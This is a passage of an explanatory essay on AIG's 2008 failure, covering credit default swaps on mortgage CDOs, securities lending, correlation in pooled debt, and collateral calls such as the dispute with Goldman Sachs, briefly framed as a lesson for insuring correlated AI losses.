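# AIG's failure in 2008 and the insurance of catastrophic AI risk

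## What was AIG, and what does an insurer need in order to keep its promises?

American International Group, or AIG, was the largest insurance organisation in the world until September 2008, when it came within about a day of running out of cash. It had 76 million customers in more than 130 countries. On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, offered it a loan of up to 85 billion dollars, and AIG's directors accepted that evening. The government eventually made a total of 182.3 billion dollars in assistance available, according to *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015).

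Two activities brought the group down. One was the sale of credit default swaps, contracts in which AIG promised to cover other firms' losses on debt, some of it tied to American home loans. The other was securities lending. AIG lent out its life insurance companies' bonds in exchange for cash and put much of the cash into mortgage investments. The two losses were of similar size, though most accounts of the collapse focus on the swaps. AIG lost more than 30 billion dollars on the swaps, by McDonald and Paulson's count, and at least 21 billion on securities lending. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which reviewed the Treasury's rescue spending for Congress, gave the swaps more weight in *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), judging that they would probably have brought AIG down on their own. It also found that each problem made the other worse,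 since both groups of trading partners were demanding cash from AIG in the same weeks.

This history raises the general question of what allows an insurer to pay when a great many claims arrive together. Insurers of losses from AI would face the same question if one faulty model could harm thousands of their customers at once.

### How an insurer works

An insurer collects money now in exchange for a promise to pay claims later. Suppose a company insures 10,000 houses, each worth 200,000 dollars, and each house has a one in a thousand chance of burning down in a given year. The company should expect ten fires and 2 million dollars of claims a year. If every owner pays an annual premium of 250 dollars, the company collects 2.5 million, and the extra half million covers its costs and some profit. Nobody knows which houses will burn, but the total is fairly predictable. If the fires are independent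 of one another, a year with twenty or more should happen about once every 300 years.

That proviso fails if the same houses stand side by side in a dry pine forest and, once in a thousand years, a single fire destroys them all. The average loss is still ten houses a year, but the claims from that fire come to 2 billion dollars, and the company would need eight hundred years of premiums to pay them. This is called accumulation risk, the risk that one event produces claims on many policies that looked independent.

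An insurer holds reserves against ordinary claims. These are its estimate of what it will have to pay on policies already sold, including for losses that customers have not yet reported. The estimate can be badly wrong, particularly for liability claims that take years to settle. At the end of 2000, AIG estimated that the outstanding claims of its general insurance companies would cost 27.0 billion dollars after reinsurance. Its *Form 10-K* for 2007, the annual report that American public companies file with the securities regulator, put the cost of those same claims at 44.5 billion. Asbestos and pollution claims, which often cause such overruns, accounted for only a small part of the difference.

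An insurer needs enough capital, meaning what it owns beyond what it expects to owe, to survive an error like that or a bad year. In 2005, when catastrophes were heavy and AIG also had to add to its reserves, its general insurance business had about $105 in claims and expenses for every $100 of premium, compared with about $90 in 2007. American state regulators set a capital target for each insurer that rises with the riskiness of its investments and policies. If an insurer falls below the target, they intervene by degrees, from requiring a corrective plan to taking control of the company.

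Insurers can cover their worst losses with reinsurance, which is insurance they buy from other insurers. The company with the 10,000 houses might pay the first 4 million dollars of claims itself in any year and buy reinsurance for the rest. AIG's general insurers did roughly this, accepting a customer's whole risk and then buying reinsurance for whatever exceeded the amount they wished to keep. In 2007 they wrote 58.8 billion dollars of premiums and kept 47.1 billion after paying for reinsurance. Reinsurance helps only if the reinsurer has the money to pay its share of the claims after a disaster such as a forest fire.

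A homeowner can claim on a fire policy only after a fire, however nervous he becomes about the insurer. Ordinary insurers can therefore invest premiums for years without much fear that all their customers will ask for cash at once. Both of the activities that ruined AIG lacked this protection.

### Mortgage securities, swaps and lent bonds

A bank that has made 1,000 home loans of 200,000 dollars each can sell them to a separate company, which raises the money by issuing 200 million dollars of bonds called mortgage-backed securities. The bondholders receive what the homeowners pay each month and bear the loss when homeowners stop paying. Many of the securities involved in AIG's failure were backed by subprime loans, which are loans to people with weak credit records.

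A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a security backed by a pool of other debts and divided into slices that take losses in a fixed order. A pool of 100 million dollars might have a bottom slice of 10 million, a middle slice of 20 million and a top slice of 70 million. If the debts in the pool lose 12 million, the bottom slice loses everything, the middle slice loses 2 million and the top slice loses nothing. The top slice loses money only if losses exceed 30 million. Bankers called such a top slice super-senior. AIG's trouble came from super-senior slices of multi-sector CDOs, whose pools mixed several kinds of asset-backed debt and, in AIG's case, held largely mortgage securities. McDonald and Paulson point out that the debts in a CDO were often the riskier slices of earlier mortgage securities. A national fall in house prices could therefore damage much of such a pool at once.

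A credit default swap is a contract whose seller, for a regular fee, covers the buyer's loss if the borrower defaults on a named bond or loan. For example, a bank might hold $10 million of a company's bonds and pay $20,000 a year for a swap on them. If the company pays its debts, the seller keeps the fees and owes nothing. If the company defaults and the bonds fall to $4 million in value, the seller owes $6 million, equal to 300 years of fees. The $10 million is the notional, the face amount of the debt that the swap covers. The notional usually exceeds the likely loss, though not always by much. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, an auction valued its debt at 8.625 cents on the dollar, so sellers of swaps on Lehman owed more than 91 cents for each dollar covered, according to Walker-Bright and Law in *AIG's Financial Distress*.

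The seller of a swap may have to find cash long before any default. Suppose the company in the example is still paying its debts but looks shakier, and a replacement for the bank's swap would now cost 1 million dollars more than the old one for its remaining term. The old contract is now worth 1 million dollars to the bank, and the seller has lost the same amount on paper. Depending on the contract, the bank may demand that sum in cash or securities, known as collateral, as a guarantee that the seller will pay if the company defaults. This demand is a collateral call. The bank returns the collateral if the company recovers, so handing it over is not the same as paying a claim, but the seller must still have it available when the bank asks. A fire insurer does not have to give its policyholders collateral when a dry summer makes fires more likely.

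In securities lending, a life insurer lends out bonds that it plans to keep for many years. Nearly all of AIG's loans ran for one month. A bank that wants a bond worth 100 dollars, perhaps to deliver it to a customer, typically gives the insurer 102 dollars in cash as collateral. The insurer invests the cash, passes part of the yield to the bank and keeps the rest. When the bank returns the bond, the insurer must return the 102 dollars. It can do this easily if it has put the cash into something short-term and easy to sell. If it has bought a thirty-year mortgage security instead, it must find another bank willing to borrow the bond, or sell the security at whatever price it can get that week.

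### The group at the end of 2007

Cornelius Starr founded AIG, and Hank Greenberg, who ran it from 1968 to 2005, took it into more than a hundred countries. At the end of 2007, AIG reported 1.06 trillion dollars of assets, about 116,000 employees and 95.8 billion dollars of equity, the shareholders' stake after subtracting everything the group owed. That is roughly nine cents of equity for each dollar of assets. The group reported its business in four lines, with these operating results in billions of dollars:

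| Line of business | Main activities | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General Insurance | Property, liability, workers' compensation and mortgage cover; reinsurance | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| Life Insurance & Retirement Services | Life policies, annuities, retirement savings | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Financial Services | Aircraft leasing, consumer loans, capital markets | 0.4 | −9.5 |
| Asset Management | Investment funds, advice, private banking | 1.5 | 1.2 |

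The loss in Financial Services came from AIG Financial Products (AIGFP), the unit that sold the swaps. AIG marked down the value of the swaps by 11.5 billion dollars during 2007. Until then, AIGFP had looked like a modest source of profit, contributing 7 percent of the group's net income in 2006.

AIG was a holding company whose main assets were its shares in other companies, 245 of them by Walker-Bright and Law's count. Each insurer among them had its own policyholders and capital, and American states regulated the domestic insurers to protect those policyholders, not the parent's shareholders. Some large transfers within the group, including certain dividends to the parent, needed a regulator's approval. The parent therefore could not draw freely on the group's trillion dollars of assets when it was short of cash. On 12 September 2008, with downgrades expected the following week, AIG's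 executives told Federal Reserve officials that the holding company had 8 billion dollars in cash.

AIGFP was outside this arrangement. It was not an insurance company, and the parent guaranteed its debts. Its customers therefore relied on the credit rating of the whole group, which is a rating agency's grade of a borrower's ability to pay. AIG had held the top grade, AAA, from Standard & Poor's since 1983, which very few financial companies could match. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, the rating let AIGFP borrow cheaply and get easier collateral terms than its competitors. But the guarantee also exposed the parent immediately to AIGFP's losses, while cash in the insurance companies was hard to move to AIGFP.

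Securities lending exposed AIG's life insurers to losses on investments made by a non-insurance subsidiary. Acting as the insurers' agent, the subsidiary lent out their bonds, invested the cash it received, and split the income with them equally. Losses on those investments fell largely on the insurers. AIG wrote in its annual report that it intended to support any insurance subsidiary whose capital fell too low, and at that date none in the United States had fallen below its target. But AIG's ability to provide that support depended on its own finances, which depended on the same mortgage market as the investments. Economists call this wrong-way risk, meaning that whoever has promised to pay is weakest when the payment falls due.

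### Why a swap was not an insurance policy

AIGFP's swaps covered 527 billion dollars of debt at the end of 2007. In ordinary speech, AIG was insuring that debt. Walker-Bright and Law, lawyers for policyholders, argue that that description is accurate in substance, because the buyer pays a premium to pass on a risk that neither side controls. In their view, the only real difference is that buyers and sellers can trade swaps to others.

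That understates the difference somewhat. The seller of a swap may have to post collateral before any loss has occurred, and the buyer need not own the debt that the swap covers, so a speculator can buy one to bet on a default. The Congressional Oversight Panel compares the pay-off to that of a put option, a right to sell something at a fixed price. Still, the lawyers are right on the most important point here, that a seller of swaps takes on the same kind of obligation as an insurer. The seller needs money behind that obligation for the same reason.

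The law did not require AIGFP to hold that money. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 exempted swaps from federal regulation, and no state applied its insurance rules to them. An AIG company that insured a warehouse had to hold reserves and capital under a state regulator's supervision, but no comparable rule set how much AIGFP had to hold against a swap. Readers of AIG's balance sheet could not see the size of the promise either, because under the accounting rules of the time the swap portfolio did not appear there directly.

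### From the founding of AIGFP to the federal loan

The dates below come from McDonald and Paulson and from the Congressional Oversight Panel, who disagree about when AIGFP sold its first swap on a multi-sector CDO.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1987 | AIG creates AIG Financial Products. |
| 1998 | AIGFP sells its first credit default swap, in a deal with the bank JP Morgan. |
| 2003 or 2004 | AIGFP begins to sell swaps on multi-sector CDOs (McDonald and Paulson give the earlier year, the Congressional Oversight Panel the later). |
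| Spring 2005 | AIG's board forces Greenberg out during investigations of the company's accounts, and Standard & Poor's lowers the group's rating from AAA to AA. |
| December 2005 | AIGFP reportedly decides to stop selling new swaps of this kind, but completes the deals already in progress. |
| 9 August 2007 | AIG discloses its swaps on multi-sector CDOs to the public for the first time. |
| Third quarter of 2007 | AIG's securities lending reaches its peak of 88.4 billion dollars. |
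| May and June 2008 | Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, the three main rating agencies, all lower AIG's rating. |
| 15 September 2008 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy. The three agencies lower AIG's rating again, and AIG pays out 5.2 billion dollars in one day to banks returning borrowed securities. |
| 16 September 2008 | The Federal Reserve authorises its loan, and AIG's board accepts the terms. |

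## Why did AIG believe that its mortgage guarantees could hardly lose money?

AIGFP's swaps on multi-sector CDOs covered only the super-senior slices, and its managers thought the debts in each pool were varied enough to make losses large enough to reach those slices almost impossible. In effect, they were relying on an estimate of how often the debts would fail together. An error in that estimate does not change the average loss on a pool, but it can make a top slice far riskier than it looks.

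### Why correlation defeats pooling

An insurer might sell 1,000 contracts of equal size, each with a 1 percent chance of a total loss in any year. On average, ten would fail each year, and the insurer would lose 1 percent of the total sum insured. If the contracts are independent, even a one-in-a-thousand year would bring only about 21 failures, a loss of 2.1 percent.

Now let all the contracts depend partly on the same economy. A simple and common way to do this, the one-factor model, gives each contract a score for the year:

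score = √ρ · M + √(1−ρ) · E

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for every contract, and E is the contract's own luck, which differs from one contract to the next. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. The number ρ (rho) is the correlation between the scores of any two contracts. If ρ is zero, the economy has no effect on the scores, and if it is one, all the contracts fail or survive together.

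A contract fails if its score falls below a cut-off, which depends on its probability of failure, p. Write Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse, which turns a probability back into a value of x. The cut-off is then Φ⁻¹(p). In the one-in-a-thousand year M is −Φ⁻¹(0.999), or about −3.09, and the share of a large pool that fails is:

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ · Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1−ρ))

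Let p be 0.01 and ρ be 0.2. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.326, and √ρ · Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 0.4472 × 3.090, or 1.382. Their sum is −0.944, which divided by √0.8, or 0.894, gives −1.056, and Φ(−1.056) is about 0.146. The pool's one-in-a-thousand loss is therefore about 14.6 percent, seven times as much as when the contracts were independent, although no single contract has become riskier. Expanding the pool to 100,000 contracts would reduce this loss to about 1.1 percent if they were independent, but with ρ at 0.2 it would stay at about 14.6 percent.

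Suppose an insurer covers only the top slice of this pool, which starts to lose money once the pool has lost 10 percent. The values of ρ below are illustrations, not estimates for the debts AIG guaranteed.

| Correlation (ρ) | Pool's loss in the one-in-a-thousand year | Top slice's loss in that year, as a share of the slice | How often the top slice loses anything |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 0% | Practically never |
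| 0.2 | 14.6% | 5% | About once in 240 years |
| 0.4 | 31.6% | 24% | About once in 57 years |

AIG's deals had cushions of about this size. McDonald and Paulson describe one, Adirondack 2005-1, a $1.5 billion CDO that the investment bank Goldman Sachs created in 2005. AIG covered the top two slices, which made up 88 percent of the total, so the slices beneath them would absorb losses of up to 12 percent of the total. Bankers call this threshold the attachment point. Securities backed by home loans were to make up about 79 percent of the pool.

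Matters were worse because many of the securities in such pools were themselves slices of other pools. For example, a CDO might buy one thin slice from each of 100 pools of home loans in different parts of the country. Each slice starts to lose money when its pool has lost 4 percent and is worthless at 6 percent. If a few regions do badly, the CDO loses a few of its holdings and its top slice is safe. But if house prices fall nationally and every pool loses 7 percent, all 100 thin slices are worthless, and so is the top slice of the CDO, even though the pools have repaid 93 percent of the money lent. AIG's CDOs also held commercial mortgages and other debts, but they had the same weakness.

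The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, compared independent debts to coin flips, where one result doesn't affect the next, and mortgage securities to sliced bread, where one mouldy slice usually means more. *The CDO Machine* describes how poorly the rating agencies had estimated this correlation. Gary Witt, a former manager at Moody's, told the commission that the agency had no good model for the correlations between mortgage securities, so its staff "made them up" by asking analysts how closely related the securities seemed. Moody's later based its estimates on a period of rising house prices and few missed payments, and concluded that two mortgage securities were less closely correlated than two securities backed by credit card or car loans. After the market collapsed, it assumed correlations two to three times as high.

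These errors affected AIGFP even though it had its own model. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, AIGFP relied on the CDOs' high ratings as well as on the lower-ranking slices that would absorb losses before the slices it guaranteed.

### The portfolio at the end of 2007

Mortgage CDOs were a small part of what AIGFP had covered. McDonald and Paulson divide the 527 billion dollars of notional as follows:

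| Debt covered by the swaps | Notional, billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Corporate loans | 230 |
| Prime residential mortgages | 149 |
| Corporate debt, including pools of company loans | 70 |
| Multi-sector CDOs | 78 |
| Total | 527 |

Most buyers of the first two kinds of swap, which had a total notional value of 379 billion dollars, were European banks. A bank could hold less capital against loans that AIG had guaranteed, and AIG expected the banks to end these swaps once new capital rules applied to them. AIG marked the swaps down by 379 million dollars in 2008, only 0.1 percent of their notional value. The swaps on corporate debt also held up fairly well, and the *Hank Greenberg Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which presents the former chief executive's side, describes that programme as a success without significant losses.

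Swaps on multi-sector CDOs produced 98 percent of AIG's swap losses in 2007. At the end of September 2008, about 77 percent of these swaps, by value, covered CDOs with some exposure to subprime loans. The Congressional Oversight Panel traced AIGFP's losses to 125 of its roughly 44,000 contracts. Those 125 all depended heavily on American property, so the portfolio was less diversified than its size made it look.

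AIGFP's swaps were also one-sided. A bank that trades swaps usually buys protection from some firms and sells it to others, so its gains and losses roughly cancel, but AIGFP mostly sold. As McDonald and Paulson point out, it would lose money if house prices fell and earn nothing beyond its fees if they rose.

### A swap as a bond bought with borrowed money

Selling a swap is as large a bet as borrowing money to buy the bonds it covers. In McDonald and Paulson's example, a firm borrows $50 at 5 percent and buys $50 of risky one-year bonds that pay 15 percent. If the bonds pay in full, the firm receives $57.50, repays $52.50 and keeps $5. If the bonds return only $30, the firm still owes $52.50 and loses $22.50. A firm that sells a swap on the same bonds borrows and buys nothing, but it also earns $5 if the bonds pay in full and loses $22.50 if they return only $30.

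AIG's reported assets at the end of 2007 were 11.1 times its equity. The swaps were equivalent to another 527 billion dollars of assets, bought entirely with debt. Including them brings the total to 1,587.5 billion dollars, or 16.6 times its equity. At that ratio, a 6 percent fall in the value of a firm's assets would wipe out its equity, compared with 9 percent at the reported ratio.

This calculation treats a dollar of swaps on sound European loans like a dollar of swaps on subprime CDOs, so it exaggerates the danger of most of the portfolio. McDonald and Paulson called the adjustment crude in an earlier version of their paper. The resulting ratio was also not extraordinary. MetLife, another large American insurer, had assets of 15.9 times its equity and needed no rescue. AIG's property exposure was about four times its equity, much the same as at Citigroup and Bank of America, while MetLife's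 was 3.3 times. Leverage made AIG's losses harder to absorb, but the comparison with MetLife suggests that the kind of mortgage risk a firm carried, and on what terms, mattered at least as much.

### How AIG judged the risk

Gene Park, a managing director at AIGFP, told the commission that AIGFP would try to structure a deal that was "virtually riskless, and get paid a small premium". One of the slices that AIG covered in the Adirondack deal paid investors 0.32 percentage points a year more than the rate at which banks lent to each other. An investor who owned that slice could hardly have paid AIG more than those 0.32 points for protection. For covering 100 million dollars of the slice, AIG could have hoped for at most about 320,000 dollars a year.

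A fee of that size makes sense only if losses are extremely rare, and AIG did check whether they would be. Joseph Cassano, AIGFP's chief executive from 2002 until early 2008, described the procedure in his *Testimony of Joseph J. Cassano Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010). An AIGFP credit officer first analysed the proposed deal. Gary Gorton, a finance professor and consultant to the unit, then worked with its analysts to refine the deal, using an actuarial model to choose the attachment point. The parent company's credit risk committee had to approve every swap above $250 million, and any exposure above $5 billion needed approval from the chief executive or chief risk officer. AIGFP reviewed the portfolio monthly and ran stress tests every quarter.

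AIG set up its swaps so that its model showed no loss with 99.85 percent confidence, in a scenario whose average case was the worst recession since the Second World War, according to McDonald and Paulson, who cite the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. But no American recession in that period had brought a national fall in house prices like the one that began in 2006. The remaining 0.15 percent is also hard to interpret without an assumption about how losses on different deals were correlated. If it applied to each deal separately and the deals were independent, AIG might occasionally lose money on one of its 125 contracts, but if the same event could hit all of them, dozens could lose money together in a rare year.

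The model's larger omission was the collateral calls that could follow if the CDOs' market value fell. It estimated only whether AIG would eventually have to pay for defaults. The commission found that AIGFP had made no provision for declines in market value, "a decision that would prove fatal". Consistent with this, Cassano told the commission that AIGFP chose a model for estimating the market value of the swaps in September 2007, and he called the process the first of its kind at the unit. Goldman Sachs had already demanded almost 2 billion dollars of collateral in July, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). AIG's layers of approval had assessed the risk of default, but the company had no comparable procedure for assessing collateral calls, which would determine how much cash it needed.

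In his best-known remark, Cassano told investors in August 2007 that it was hard, "without being flippant", to imagine a reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose one dollar on these swaps, as quoted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. He told the commission in 2010 that he had meant actual payments for defaults, not accounting losses. That reading is plausible and consistent with how AIGFP had modelled the deals from the start. But an investor who wanted to know whether AIG might run short of cash would have learned little from a remark about default payments.

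AIGFP's pay scheme fits better with managers who believed in their model than with managers who expected it to fail and sold the swaps for the bonuses. They were well paid, and in some years Cassano earned twice as much as the parent's chief executive. But according to Cassano, who ran the scheme himself, the unit's highest earners had to leave up to 45 percent of their pay in AIGFP's own debt for several years, without a guarantee, so they too would lose money in a collapse.

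### The decision to stop, and why exposure still grew

Cassano testified that in mid-2005 his head trader became concerned that changes in subprime lending had made new deals riskier than old ones. The group that looked into this in the autumn disagreed among themselves, but the trader concluded that AIGFP should stop covering CDOs that contained subprime loans. At the end of the year AIGFP decided to do so, and it told the market in February 2006.

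It was a good decision, and many competitors did the opposite. CDO issuance grew from $157 billion in 2004 to $557 billion in 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit rating woes sent AIG spiraling*. Gorton told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that it seemed "kind of odd" to watch the market carry on, given what AIGFP had concluded.

Two years after AIG decided to stop, it nevertheless held more mortgage risk than when it made that decision. The first reason was that AIGFP finished the deals it was already working on. According to ThinkAdvisor's account of the commission's findings, it completed 37 between September 2005 and July 2006, including one on a CDO with 93 percent of its assets in subprime loans. Cassano said that AIGFP never lowered its standards for any deal, which would mean that they allowed a pool made up almost entirely of the loans that had alarmed his head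 trader.

AIGFP sold another 36 billion dollars of swaps on super-senior slices in 2005. According to ThinkAdvisor's *What Greenberg Might Have Said* (2008), Greenberg, who had lost his job that March, later repeated press reports that AIGFP wrote as many swaps on CDOs in the following nine months as in the previous seven years. He had an obvious interest in blaming his successors, but McDonald and Paulson also found that AIG issued more than half of its swaps after the downgrades that spring. Cassano replied that the portfolio had grown faster in percentage terms in earlier years. Both can be true, since a small portfolio can grow tenfold while adding fewer dollars than a large one that doubles, but AIG's ability to pay depended on the dollar amount. Greenberg later argued that AIG should have left the business when it lost its AAA rating, though the Congressional Oversight Panel found no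 evidence that he had pressed for this at the time.

The second reason was that AIGFP kept the old swaps and did little to protect itself against losses on them. Cassano said his team had considered a hedge, meaning a position that gains when the swaps lose, and decided against it because lending standards were still sound when banks made the older loans. AIGFP bought some small hedges in 2006, but according to the Panel they were never large enough to protect a book of about $70 billion.

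Some of the old deals also changed after AIG signed them. The managers of certain CDOs could replace loans that borrowers had repaid with newer ones, including the particularly bad loans of 2006 and 2007. The Panel stressed these replacements, but its figures suggest that they were not the main problem. They made up less than 10 percent of the multi-sector book. Even with the other deals that AIGFP closed in 2006 and 2007, debts from those two years came to about 26 percent of the book, and only 37 percent of that portion had exposure to subprime or slightly better loans. Most of the risk lay in debts from 2005 and earlier, which AIGFP had examined and trusted.

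McDonald and Paulson found that AIG's securities lending business put cash into property investments faster after 2005, just as AIGFP was trying to stop taking on more housing risk. The two units had reached different conclusions about the same market, and the group's total exposure rose.

In December 2007 Cassano told investors that AIG had "limited exposure" to subprime mortgages because it had largely stopped writing such swaps two years earlier. This reasoning was weak because AIG's exposure depended on the swaps it still had, and its multi-sector swaps covered $78 billion at the end of that month. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that a newly released list of the securities AIG had covered could bring fresh scrutiny of Cassano's statement.

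### Were the assets sound after all?

Cassano has never accepted that the swaps were bad business. In his 2010 testimony he said there would have been "few, if any, realized losses" on them if the rescue had not ended the contracts early. He had described the CDOs as "money good", meaning that they would repay in full whatever happened to their price. Mark Hutchings, who ran AIG's securities lending, said much the same about that business's mortgage investments. On this view, AIG failed because frightened investors priced sound assets far too low.

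This can be tested because vehicles that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up bought most of the assets in late 2008, and published records identify those assets. McDonald and Paulson followed these securities until October 2014 and measured write-downs, the principal that investors will no longer receive. The table gives write-downs as a share of the securities' original face value.

| Assets | At purchase in late 2008 | At resale, mostly 2011–2012 | By October 2014 |
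|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Securities-lending assets | 0.04% | 1.8% | 5.1% |
| CDOs covered by AIG's swaps | 0% | 6.9% | 12.0% |

In late 2008 almost none of these losses had appeared, but that was weak evidence that Cassano was right, because losses on senior slices show up late. By 2014, 36 percent of the securities-lending assets and 59 percent of the CDOs had suffered write-downs, and the totals could still rise because about a third of the principal was outstanding. The CDO figures are estimates based on the debts inside them, since issuers do not report such losses before a CDO matures.

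These results refute the claim that the assets were money good. A 12 percent loss is also serious for a seller of cheap protection. The Adirondack slice could have paid at most 0.32 percent a year, and at that rate AIG would need more than 37 years of fees to cover the loss.

The results do not show that the prices of 2008 were right. The vehicle that took over the CDOs paid about 47 percent of face value for them. A buyer at that price seems to have allowed for a loss of much more than 12 percent, even after adding something for delay and uncertainty. Some of the discount may well have reflected panic and a shortage of buyers. Yet when the vehicle sold the remaining claims, mainly in 2012, it received only about 50 percent of face value, although markets were much calmer. That price may have been low because the better debts had already been repaid. McDonald and Paulson conclude that it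 is generally impossible, even with hindsight, to separate the effects of illiquidity and expected losses on a fall in price. Buyers in 2008 had to allow for many possible outcomes, including some much worse than the actual one, which government intervention helped to shape.

Cassano's defence therefore has some merit. The write-downs on the CDOs came to 9.9 billion dollars by 2014, about a tenth of AIG's equity at the end of 2007. AIG could probably have paid those losses if it had owed nothing until they arrived and had had no other troubles. But it lost 99.3 billion dollars in 2008 from all causes, more than its entire equity, and its swaps required it to post collateral before the CDO losses arrived.

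## How did falling prices become demands for cash?

AIG recorded its first credit loss on the swaps, only $15 million, in the last quarter of 2008, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel. By 16 September, it had already handed $22.4 billion of collateral to the buyers of its swaps on multi-sector CDOs, because the CDOs had fallen in price and its own credit rating had fallen.

### What the contracts required

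AIGFP negotiated its swaps directly with each buyer. The standard contract for such deals has an annex, which the two sides can alter, that sets out when one must give the other collateral. In a strict version, the losing side hands over collateral equal to its full loss whenever the contract's value changes. Most of AIGFP's contracts were less strict, as McDonald and Paulson explain. Some required no collateral, and most required it only if the CDO lost more than an agreed percentage of its value, called the threshold. The threshold often depended on AIG's credit rating, and in some contracts on the CDO's rating too.

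Suppose a bank owns a super-senior slice with a face value of 1 billion dollars and has bought a swap on it with a 4 percent threshold. AIG posts nothing for the first 40 million dollars of any fall in value. Beyond that, it owes:

collateral = notional × (percentage fall in value − threshold)

If the slice falls to 90 percent of its face value, it has lost 100 million dollars, and the bank can call for 60 million. If the price then recovers to 95 percent, the bank must return 50 million of that. If the price instead stays at 90 percent but the rating agencies downgrade AIG, the downgrade removes the threshold, and the bank can call for the full 100 million.

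| Price of the slice, as a share of face value | Collateral due with an 8% threshold | With a 4% threshold | With no threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 97% | 0 | 0 | $30 million |
| 90% | $20 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| 80% | $120 million | $160 million | $200 million |
| 50% | $420 million | $460 million | $500 million |

These sums are large compared with the fees. At the rate on the Adirondack deal, AIG could have earned at most 3.2 million dollars a year on a swap of this size, so a call for 60 million would equal almost 19 years of fees.

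McDonald and Paulson give three examples of AIG's terms in December 2007. Goldman Sachs had 44 swaps covering $17.09 billion, with a threshold of 4 percent while AIGFP's rating stayed in the AA category. The French bank Société Générale had 38 swaps covering $18.64 billion, with a threshold of 8 percent that shrank if either AIGFP or the CDO lost its high rating. The British bank RBS had four swaps covering $1.35 billion and a threshold of zero, so it could call for collateral after any fall in value.

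Linking the collateral thresholds to AIG's rating was especially dangerous because a collapse in mortgage securities would hurt both the CDOs and AIG. AIG was therefore likely to lose the thresholds just when prices were low and cash was hard to find.

Martin Sullivan, AIG's chief executive, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he learned of the collateral terms only when the calls began in July 2007. The chief financial officer, chief risk officer and chief credit officer said the same. Cassano knew about the terms, as did Alan Frost, AIGFP's main swap salesman, who believed they were standard in the industry. The parent company had approved every large swap, but its senior executives apparently did not understand what could require it to post cash.

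### The dispute with Goldman Sachs

On 10 July 2007 the rating agencies began downgrading hundreds of mortgage securities. Goldman Sachs lowered its estimates of the CDOs' value, and on 27 July it demanded 1.8 billion dollars from AIGFP. The *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* (2010), which the commission compiled from the two firms' records, describes what happened next. Goldman soon cut the demand to 1.2 billion because it had used the prices that buyers would offer instead of the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' prices. On 10 August, the day after Cassano's remark about not losing one dollar, AIGFP posted 450 million dollars, and both sides signed a letter stating that they still disagreed.

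The two firms could not settle the matter by looking up a price, because these CDOs hardly traded. Each dealer made its own estimate, and the estimates varied enormously. An AIGFP spreadsheet from November 2007 included these values, in cents per dollar of face value:

| CDO | Goldman Sachs | Another dealer | AIGFP's model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Duke Funding | 70 | 85 (Merrill Lynch) | 99.81 |
| Ischus CDO II | 55 | 90 (Credit Suisse) | 99.92 |
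| Altius II Funding | 87.5 | 85 (Credit Suisse) | 100 |
| Sherwood Funding | 60 | 90 (Morgan Stanley) | 100 |

For a billion dollars of Ischus with a 4 percent threshold, AIG would have owed $410 million at Goldman's price, $60 million at Credit Suisse's price and nothing according to AIG's own model.

AIGFP's traders suspected Goldman Sachs of marking prices down on purpose. Andrew Forster, the unit's head of credit trading, passed on a rumour that the bank was doing so to hurt competitors, though he added that this might be rubbish. Goldman did stand to gain from falling prices, and in September 2007 it reported that profits on its bets against mortgages had more than made up for its losses on riskier home loans. Goldman has replied that it was stricter than other firms about valuing its holdings at current prices, and that it acted largely as an intermediary for clients in its deals with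 AIG.

Goldman also said it had been willing to sell mortgage securities to AIG at the prices it was using. Forster didn't want to buy them even at 90 cents on the dollar. He thought they could fall further, and he knew that if AIG bought at 90, its accountants would expect it to value its other positions at 90 as well.

If all the CDOs in Goldman's 44 swaps had been worth 90 cents on the dollar, a price Forster thought too high to pay, AIG would have owed about $1 billion under a 4 percent threshold. It posted less than half of that, which weakens its case considerably. Goldman's prices were usually lower than other dealers', so AIG had reason to question them, but the other dealers' figures were often not offers to trade either. AIG's model of defaults did not help it find the right price.

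AIG had another reason to resist Goldman's prices, because accepting them would force it to report a large loss. At a meeting with the auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers, on 29 November 2007, Cassano estimated that those prices could cost AIG 5 billion dollars that quarter, and Sullivan said that this would eliminate the quarter's profit. AIG hoped to reduce the loss by arguing that a swap had lost less value than the CDO it covered. One auditor's notes, quoted in the *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), record Cassano saying that the difference "could be 10%". Six days after the meeting, he told investors that the estimated loss was about 1.5 billion dollars, but he did not mention that one of the methods behind the estimate included a 3.6-billion-dollar adjustment for this difference. In February AIG reported a loss of 11.1 billion dollars on its swaps for the quarter.

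Meanwhile, most of AIGFP's collateral went to Goldman, the buyer that pressed hardest. Société Générale held back a call based on Goldman's prices after AIGFP warned that it would dispute the call, and Cassano told investors that some such calls "go away". Goldman did not drop its calls, and its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, telephoned Sullivan that autumn to complain of "noncommercial behavior", according to HousingWire. AIGFP posted another 1.55 billion dollars on 23 November and asked for it back a week later, but Goldman kept the money. At the end of the year Goldman held 89 percent of all the collateral that AIGFP had posted on these swaps, though by the commission's count it had bought only about 27 percent of the swaps.

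### How the calls grew in 2008

Critics have blamed Goldman for deepening AIG's troubles, and its executives rejected that charge before the commission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs execs defend pursuit of payments from AIG* (2010). Goldman's early calls did drain cash from AIG, and Cassano believed they had prompted at least one call from Société Générale. But in 2008 the other buyers' calls caught up with Goldman's. The figures below, from the commission's timeline and from McDonald and Paulson, are in billions of dollars and cover all AIG's swaps on multi-sector CDOs.

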